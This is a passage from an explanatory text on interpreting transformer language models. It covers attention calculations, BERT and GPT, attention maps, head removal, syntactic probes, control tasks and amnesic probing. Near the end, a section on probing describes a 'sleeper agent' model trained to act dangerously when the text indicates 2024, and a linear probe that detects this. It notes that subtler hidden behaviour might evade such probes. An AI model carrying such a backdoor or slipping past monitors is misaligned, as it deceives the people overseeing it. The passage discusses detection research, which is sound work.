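Each part of a layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so after 12 layers the residual stream at a position equals the starting vector plus 24 updates. This makes an output easier to explain. The score for a word measures how far the final vector extends along that word's direction, so (again ignoring the rescaling) the score is a sum with one term for each update. The hidden state of a simple recurrent network can't be split up this way.

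### One attention calculation over three words

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, which gives three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, the head takes that position's query and computes its dot product with the key at every position, meaning that it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It then scales these scores, turns them into weights with softmax, and averages the values using those weights. With the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

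$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose the text is the headline fragment "keys to cabinet", and the model must predict the next word from the position of "cabinet". Let the query vector at that position be (2, 0, 1, 1). Each key vector has four entries, so the head divides each score by $\sqrt{4} = 2$.

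| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | (2, 0) |
| to | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |
| cabinet | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (−2, 0) |

The weights come from the exponentials of 3, 0 and 1, which are 20.1, 1 and 2.7, each divided by their sum of 23.8. The weighted average of the values is

$$0.84\,(2, 0) + 0.04\,(0, 1) + 0.11\,(-2, 0) = (1.46,\ 0.04)$$

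If the first entry is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, the head has copied the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model chooses between "are" and "is". A fourth matrix converts the result back to the length of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the stream. A head can move information from the first word to the hundredth in one step, while a recurrent network would need 99 updates.

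The scaling matters more with longer keys. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot products have a variance of 64, so they are typically about 8 above or below zero. When two scores differ by 8, one weight is about 3,000 times the other. Softmax then hardly responds to small changes in the parameters, which slows training. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ brings the typical size of the dot products back to 1.

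A single head has only one set of weights for each position, so it can't concentrate on the subject for one purpose and on the previous word for another. The original transformer therefore had eight heads in each layer, each with its own matrices. The MLP then processes each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first half of this formula is a layer of 2,048 neurons like the three-input one described earlier, but with 512 inputs each. The second half turns their activations into an update for the residual stream.

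### BERT uses both sides, GPT only the left

OpenAI's first GPT model, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. If a head could attend to later positions during training, the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. To prevent this, the program sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

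*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction, so every position can draw on the words to both its left and right. Next-word prediction no longer works as a training task, because the next word is already part of the model's input. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them. They replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker, because the marker never appears in the ordinary text people later use the model on. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the last 10% unchanged.

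The agreement test works differently for BERT than for GPT because BERT also sees the words after the verb. Given "The keys to the cabinet", GPT can tell whether the verb should be singular or plural only from the subject. Given "The keys to the cabinet ___ on their hook", BERT can also use "their", so it might choose "are" without identifying the subject.

BERT base, the smaller version of BERT, was the same size as GPT so that the two could be compared. It averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 75.1 for GPT. Some of this gain may come from the training text, since Devlin and colleagues added Wikipedia to the books that GPT had learned from. GPT's restriction has the advantage that the model can write text one token after another.

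### Why attention looked like a window

In the three-word example, the row of weights (0.84, 0.04, 0.11) is much easier to read than a list of activations because each number belongs to a pair of words. A reader might conclude from the row that the model mainly used the word *keys*. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, and they printed examples in which heads seemed to follow the structure of a sentence. Researchers could now take any sentence and any head and draw lines between the words, with thicker lines for larger weights. These drawings are called attention maps.

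BERT base has 144 attention heads. For a passage of 128 tokens, each head computes a 128 × 128 table of weights, which makes about 2.4 million weights in total. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured the heads systematically instead of picking out striking attention maps.

They started by looking for simple attention patterns in 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Others spread their attention over the whole passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half the attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of each of the two paragraphs in a passage. This was strange because the separator has no meaning of its own and occurs only twice in 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention.

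Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues also calculated how much BERT's error would change if each attention weight changed slightly, and found that from layer 5 onwards, changes in attention to separators had very little effect. They doubted that the separators collect a summary of the paragraph for other heads to read, because heads at the separator positions put over 90% of their attention on the separators themselves and so gather very little from the words.

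Softmax helps to explain this behaviour because it makes the weights in a row add up to 1, so a head must assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports the same effect in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. A variant of softmax that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1 reduces the effect. The largest weight in a row may therefore show only where a head's attention goes by default when no token is relevant.

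### Specialist heads and whole sentences

Clark and colleagues then tested how well individual heads matched grammatical relations. They used dependency grammar, which links every word in a sentence but one to another word that it depends on. In "The keys open the cabinet", "cabinet" depends on "open" as its direct object, and the second "the" depends on "cabinet" as its determiner. For each word, the researchers took the other word to which a head gave the most attention as that head's prediction, with no additional training. They compared the best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

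Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, using different sentences and ignoring the direction of each link. The table puts their results beside those of Clark and colleagues for BERT base, as percentages of links found:

| Relation | BERT base, best head | Fixed distance | BERT large, best head | Fixed distance |
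|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

Picking the best of hundreds of heads is bound to inflate the scores somewhat. But Htut and colleagues also tested a BERT with random weights, and its best heads scored only 11 to 22%, so selection alone can't explain the match for objects and determiners. The match is much weaker for the subject relation, which verb agreement depends on, and no single head in either model finds subjects reliably.

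Results from translation models hint at when such a head develops. For *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into Russian. On a standard collection of translated text, the best head linked verbs to their subjects 45% of the time, while always picking the word at a fixed distance from the verb worked 35% of the time. On film subtitles, the figures were 77% and 45%. Subjects varied more in the subtitles, where many were "I" or "you" and only 47% were in the third person, compared with about 91% in the first collection. Voita and colleagues suggest that this variety makes finding the subject more important, though they didn't test the idea.

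No single head can parse a whole sentence well. In BERT base, the best head linked 34.5% of words correctly, compared with 26.3% for always linking a word to its right-hand neighbour. To give each head a better chance, Htut and colleagues used an algorithm that finds the tree connecting all the words with the greatest total attention weight, and they gave it the correct root word. The best trees were still only slightly better than those from the neighbour rule. Htut and colleagues concluded that some heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, but none handles the full range well.

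Clark and colleagues got much better results by combining heads. They trained a small classifier on sentences with known trees to predict links from a weighted sum of all 144 attention maps, and it linked 61% of words correctly. A second version, which reached 77%, also received the two words as vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. It could then weight the heads differently for each pair of words, relying on the determiner head for "the" and "cat", for instance. A classifier that used word vectors and the distances between words but no attention reached 58%, and one that used word vectors with attention maps from a BERT with mostly random weights reached 30%.

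The 77% result is compatible with the poor trees that Htut and colleagues extracted. Together, the maps contain a lot of grammar, but it is spread over many heads, and extracting it requires training a classifier on correct trees. As with neuron B in the earlier example, the model may not use what the classifier finds. Clark and colleagues wanted to find out what BERT had learned, so they count a head that matches a grammatical relation as a finding even if BERT doesn't always use it for a given task.

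### Is attention an explanation?

Many researchers used attention maps to explain individual predictions, highlighting the words "responsible" for them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then use a single attention step to average the hidden states. One of these models gave a film review containing "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, with most of the attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed and searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. They found a set that put the attention on "was", and the probability was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

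They found such alternatives for many texts in many data sets. They also compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. In the film-review LSTM, the correlation between attention and the deletion measure was about 0.3, where 1 means they rank the words identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. One exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

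The attention formula shows how the weights can matter so little. If all three values in the three-word example were (2, 0), the average would be (2, 0) whatever the weights. An LSTM can come close to this because its hidden state at "was" already contains information from the surrounding words, including "waste". Jain and Wallace also point to this mixing of words in the hidden states as the cause. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, attention agreed much better with the other measures.

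Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had removed that part and chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to produce a single output, and its success is hardly surprising. No one had shown that a real model would ever compute those weights.

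Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When they made all the attention weights equal, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (a score of 1 means no misses or false alarms). We can't learn much from a task like this about whether attention explains anything. The drop was larger on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. This worked fairly well on film reviews, where one such model scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed by 0.62 out of a possible 0.69. Alternative weights can therefore be found even when a single model has to produce them for every text. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that Jain and Wallace's method, which adjusted the weights for each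 text separately, had made such weights seem easier to find than they are.

However, the original model's weights were more useful than the imitator's. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets to a simple network that processes each word without its context. This network scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights therefore pick out words that are informative on their own.

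Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and a faithful one matches what the model computes. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first meaningless, and that attention can still provide plausible explanations. But they also say their results should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. Jain and Wallace's warning still holds for faithfulness, which is what matters for opening a black box. The test with the simple network shows that "waste" is a useful word to attend to, but not that the LSTM's prediction depended on attending to it.

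### What one weight leaves out

These experiments used LSTMs with a single attention step, so their numbers don't carry over to BERT, but the underlying problem does, and BERT has more places where it can arise. An attention weight is how much one position's value counts in the average that a head computes for another position. It doesn't show what that value is. If the value for "keys" in the three-word example were (0, 0), the weights would still be 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, and the map would look the same, but the head would carry nothing from "keys". Its output would be (−0.22, 0.04), which points towards a singular noun.

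The word labels on an attention map can also mislead. By the eighth layer, the residual stream at "keys" contains updates from seven layers of attention, so a head that attends to that position may be picking up information from "cabinet" or the end of the sentence. The map also omits the MLPs and what later layers do with the head's output.

### Removing heads

Removing a whole head avoids some of these difficulties, because it tests whether the model uses the head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a translation model and from a BERT-base model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in four of those cases the translations improved.

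They also removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. BERT's accuracy never fell significantly. In the translation model, doing this to one layer that connects the translation to the source sentence lowered the score by 13.6 points from about 36 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Many of the heads that can be removed one at a time must therefore be useful, but do work that other heads can also do, like the two activations of 3 in the earlier example.

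Voita and colleagues removed far more heads by letting the rest of the encoder adjust. They attached a gate to each of the encoder's 48 heads, which read the source sentence, and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. With 10 heads left, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU points. The remaining heads tended to have a recognisable function, such as attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation or, in one case, picking out the rarest words in the sentence. This is better evidence for the specialist heads than their attention maps alone, because training kept them despite the penalty. But training also changed the model, so the remaining heads may have taken over functions that other heads had before.

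In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, roughly one head is needed for each hidden feature of the data and any extra heads can be removed, which may explain why training produces so many spare heads. The number of features in real text is unknown, so it can't be compared with the number of heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites later experiments in which the same head may help or interfere depending on the context and on the other heads, so a single importance score for each head is too simple.

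### Attention patterns as a starting point

Later researchers still used attention maps but drew weaker conclusions from them. Barez and colleagues describe heads mainly as components that route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. An attention map can still suggest which head to test. If a head seems to connect verbs with subjects, a researcher would now patch its output from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject and check whether the verb changes.

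Researchers also study the two halves of an attention head separately. The queries and keys determine where it attends, and the values and the output matrix determine what it adds to the residual stream. This approach led to the discovery of induction heads in GPT-style models. These heads help the model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, which Karpathy's LSTM could not do with "Mary".

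## Probes: what can be read from a model's vectors and what the model uses, 2016 to 2022

Attention maps don't show what the vectors at each position contain. Many researchers, most of them between 2016 and 2019, studied this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, for example a word's part of speech or whether the subject is plural. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

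$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the model's vector at one position in one layer, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single row of weights, so the probe measures how far $h$ extends along one direction, and $g$ turns the result into a probability. A more powerful kind, the MLP probe, puts one or more layers of neurons between $h$ and the answer.

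To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records the vectors, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the probe makes few errors. The researcher keeps the model's own parameters fixed, because otherwise training could rearrange the vectors to suit the probe. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. For some properties, this guess is right most of the time. In one data set used on BERT, a probe that labels the names of people, places and organisations was right for 93.5% of words, while guessing the most common label was right for 86.1%.

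### Correcting an LSTM's grammar

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to find where and when an LSTM's internal states contained information about whether the subject was singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM got the verb wrong, the probes also showed when this information became corrupted.

The researchers then changed the LSTM's activations while it processed difficult sentences. They back-propagated the probe's error, using the calculus that normally adjusts weights in training to adjust the activations instead. Suppose a hidden state is (0.2, 0.5) and a probe for "plural" has weights (2, −1) and no bias. The weighted sum is −0.1, which gives a probability of 0.475, so the probe predicts "singular" by a small margin. If the subject is plural, the error falls fastest when the hidden state moves along (2, −1). One update with a step size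 of 0.5 moves the state to about (0.72, 0.24) and raises the probability to 0.77. The LSTM then continues processing the sentence from the new state.

These corrections considerably improved the LSTM's accuracy on agreement, which is good evidence that it used information along the directions the probes had found. This result came a year before Lakretz and colleagues traced agreement to individual units. The corrections aren't a practical way to repair the model, because calculating the probe's error requires knowing the right answer. They may also change other information in the state. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes interventions of this type as powerful but less controllable than its own method.

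A probe can also find information that a model fails to use. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) tested an LSTM that restores the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the LSTM predicted the wrong suffix, probes could recover much of the information needed for the right one.

### A syntax tree made of distances

The best-known probe for BERT tests for the structure of whole sentences. In dependency grammar, the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store", although "store" is right next to it. A model that represented these distances could use them to identify which noun the verb should agree with.

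Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether there is one matrix $B$ that makes the following true, at least roughly, for every pair of words in every sentence:

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_T(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the model's vectors for words $w_i$ and $w_j$, and $d_T$ is the distance between the two words in the tree. Multiplying by $B$ keeps the directions that matter for the tree and shrinks or discards the others. Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the average gap between the two sides over sentences whose trees are known.

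The sentence "The keys open cabinets easily" shows how vectors can satisfy the formula exactly. Suppose multiplying by $B$ puts the words at these positions:

| Word | Depends on | Position |
|---|---|---|
| open | nothing (it is the root) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| keys | open | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cabinets | open | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| easily | open | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| The | keys | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Subtracting "cabinets" from "The" gives (1, −1, 0, 1). The squares of the entries add up to 3, which is the number of links on the path from "The" through "keys" and "open" to "cabinets". The sum also equals the number of links for every other pair of words. To recover the tree from the distances, a program looks for the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

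Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, but didn't know why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical reason. With ordinary distances, "keys" and "cabinets" would each have to be 1 away from "open" and 2 away from each other, which is possible only if the three words lie on a straight line with "open" in the middle. The same is true of "keys", "open" and "easily". But then "cabinets" and "easily" would be at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. Squared distances avoid this problem for any tree, because each new link can be at right angles to all the earlier ones, as in the table.

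Hewitt and Manning compared BERT with ELMo, a model from 2018 built from LSTMs that read the text in both directions, and with several baselines:

| Source of the tree | Links found (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors plus an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
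| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

BERT large scores far above anything that Htut and colleagues got from single attention heads. The untrained LSTM layer is the fairest comparison, since it has the same size and inputs as ELMo's first layer but has learned nothing about how words combine. It scores almost 23 points below BERT large, which is strong evidence that training put information about trees into the vectors. A matrix $B$ that keeps only 64 to 128 of BERT large's 1,024 dimensions does as well as a full one, so that information is also compact. A second probe, for depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence about 90% of the time.

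A companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, examines verb agreement in four example sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together in BERT's tree space, even when the verb had the wrong form, so the probe wasn't just matching words of the same number. But BERT's input included the verb, and nobody altered the vectors to see whether BERT's predictions would change.

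BERT's trees also differ systematically from ideal ones, in which every link would have a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. BERT's vectors may therefore represent something more graded than the trees linguists draw.

### Word senses in the same vectors

Coenen and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences containing the word "die" and plotted BERT's vectors for that word. The vectors formed separate clusters for three meanings, and within one cluster they were roughly ordered by the number of people dying.

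To measure this effect, they averaged the vectors for each sense of a word in a labelled collection and assigned each new occurrence to the nearest average. This gave an F1 score of 71.1, better than any earlier system. Always choosing the word's most common sense gives 64.8, so the gain is smaller than the neat clusters might suggest. They also trained a matrix to pick out the directions that distinguish senses. With 128 dimensions it scored 71.2, but a random matrix of the same size scored 69.6, so this is only weak evidence that senses have a small subspace of their own. The sense directions seemed to be nearly at right angles to those of the structural probe, which would let one vector hold both kinds of information without much interference.

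In another experiment, they took pairs of sentences that used a word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined them with "and". BERT's final vector for the word was closer to the wrong sense 2.4% of the time when the sentences were separate and 8.2% of the time when they were joined. Joining a random sentence had no such effect. A word's vector therefore picks up meaning from other uses of the word nearby, even where a reader would keep the senses apart.

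### From parts of speech to meaning, layer by layer

Older language software worked in stages. One program labelled parts of speech, the next found the grammatical structure, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same order in BERT's layers.

They trained a series of probes for each of eight tasks. The first could use only the word vectors from before layer 1, the next could also use layer 1, and so on up to layer 24 of BERT large. The improvement from each added layer shows where new information becomes readable. Suppose the scores are 80 with no layers, then 90, 94 and 95 as three layers are added. The improvements are 10, 4 and 1, and their average position is

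$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1}{10 + 4 + 1} = 1.4$$

Tenney and colleagues call this average the expected layer. They also let a probe combine all the layers and recorded the weight it learned to give each one. On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependency links, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing.

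The averages hide a lot of variation. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in the first seven layers, probably because simple clues settle the easy cases, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Some sentences also departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", so information about meaning seems to have helped settle the simpler question of what kind of thing "toronto" was.

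### Probes that learn random labels

A probe is itself trained, so it might learn a task that the model never learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so that "cabinet" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

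On the first layer of ELMo, the results (in %) were as follows:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored about equally well on the real task, but the large MLP learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, an MLP scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Its high score on the real task is therefore not enough to show that ELMo represents syntax.

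Memorisation can also distort comparisons between layers. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, only slightly above an untrained layer's 96.3%. But selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on lower layers get more help from recognising the word. The same problem could affect the layer order Tenney and colleagues found in BERT, since their probes got 89% of parts of speech right from the vectors entering BERT's first layer.

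Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they may be too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.5% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests showed the opposite. Random labels depend on which word is present, and the model's vectors contain that information, so a high control score can come from the model as well as from the probe.

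This dispute arises partly because it is unclear what it means for vectors to "contain" a property. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a model's vectors preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. It is therefore more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this by the length of the message needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message has to describe the probe and correct its mistakes, so it is short only if a simple probe makes few mistakes.

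### Removing what a probe can read

Even easily extracted information may be of no use to the model, like neuron B in the earlier example. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by deleting the information. If a linear probe reads a property along the direction $w$, the following formula removes that direction from $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

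One deletion is often not enough. Neurons A and B both indicated whether the subject was plural, but only A affected the output. If the first probe uses only B, the formula sets B to 0 and the output doesn't change. A second probe then finds the same information in A. Once A is also set to 0, the model gives "is" the higher probability after both subjects. Elazar and colleagues repeated this process until no linear probe could do appreciably better than guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

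They applied the method to the last layer of BERT base, whose vectors have 768 entries. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly when the original word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
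| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information didn't make BERT's predictions any worse. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did, with the largest drops on function words. In a version of the test where the word was hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

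Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT relied on it. They tested only six properties, too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a probe can read information that is unimportant to the model. They also concluded that BERT relies on dependency links. The evidence for this is weaker, because deleting the dependency information removed 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting random directions was almost as harmful.

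The deletions remove only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may recover the property from what is left. They may also remove other information correlated with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the final step and retrained it. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech, but reached only 74% for dependency links.

### Does BERT really work in stages?

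Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from one layer at a time and got a different result from Tenney and colleagues. When the word was visible, removing parts of speech did the most harm in layer 11 of 12, whereas they should matter most in the early layers if BERT works like the older software. When the word was hidden, they mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only in the late layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read can therefore be far from the layer where removing it does the most harm.

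Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original probing results and concluded that the separation into stages lacked conclusive support. Their probe, GridLoc, also accounts for a token's position, the stage of training and the random starting values. They still think that BERT's structure reflects language, but in a more complicated way than layers alone can explain. The order found by Tenney and colleagues is best read as the average order in which information becomes easy to extract, not as evidence that BERT finishes one job before starting the next.

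### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Researchers also interpreted activations without training a classifier, by looking at the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can be badly misleading. They studied the 768 entries of BERT base's final vector at a marker that opens every text. They call these entries neurons, although the entries belong to the residual stream, not an MLP layer.

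In questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active for those about the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia, it was most active for sentences about historical events, often beginning with a date. In a collection of novels, it was most active for sentences about people taking something out of a pocket or a bag. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have reached a clear but misleading interpretation.

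Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. So having a readable set of top examples doesn't make a neuron special. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

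Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so each collection's furthest sentences along a given direction come from a different part of that space. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten usually have something in common even if the direction means nothing. Finally, people readily see patterns that aren't there.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the fifth of sentences that activated a neuron least to the fifth that activated it most. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single data set and for 1.9% in all four together, still far more than chance would produce. They advised testing every interpretation on several data sets, which applies equally to directions found by linear probes.

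### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely take these objections into account. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that will do, comparing it with a control task, looking at the trend across layers, and repeating the experiment with different random starting values and data splits. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original type of control, which assigns a random part of speech to each distinct word.

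Other researchers adapt the control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from written-out reasoning in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching with a given state will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better than this control.

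Researchers are now expected to intervene on a model's vectors, as well as probe them, before claiming that the model uses a property. Besides deletion, Barez and colleagues describe patching only the part of a vector that lies along the probe's direction. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream. Steering can change a model's style or how often it refuses requests, but it may affect several features at once.

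Linear probes work best when the goal is only to detect something. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the text indicates the year 2023 and dangerously when it indicates 2024. The researchers averaged the model's activations after it answered "yes" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average after "no". They then measured how far new activations extended along the resulting direction. A randomly chosen dangerous case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one over 99% of the time, although the examples used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

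A monitor like this needs only one multiplication per entry of the vector, and it works whether or not the model uses the direction, as long as the direction predicts the behaviour. Because the method is so simple, it is also a natural baseline for sparse autoencoders. But MacDiarmid and colleagues think the method worked because the two kinds of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A probe could miss a hidden behaviour that changed the activations less, and Barez and colleagues advise against judging a model's safety from probes alone.

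## GPT-style models taken apart into circuits, 2021 to 2024

Probes show what information a model's vectors contain. From about 2021, many researchers turned to finding which components compute a given output, and how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from asking why a model made one decision to asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

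Researchers who take a model apart look for circuits, small sets of connected components that each carry out a particular behaviour. They first looked for circuits of neurons in image models. In language models, the early successes were circuits of attention heads.

### What a head reads and writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started with the simplest transformers they could train, which had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They describe each head as reading from the residual stream and writing to it. In a one-layer model, nothing comes between the head and the tokens themselves, so multiplying the head's matrices together gives its effects on particular words. If token $a$ came earlier in the text and the current token is $b$, the head changes the score of a possible next token $c$ by

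$$A(b, a) \times e_c^\top W_O W_V x_a$$

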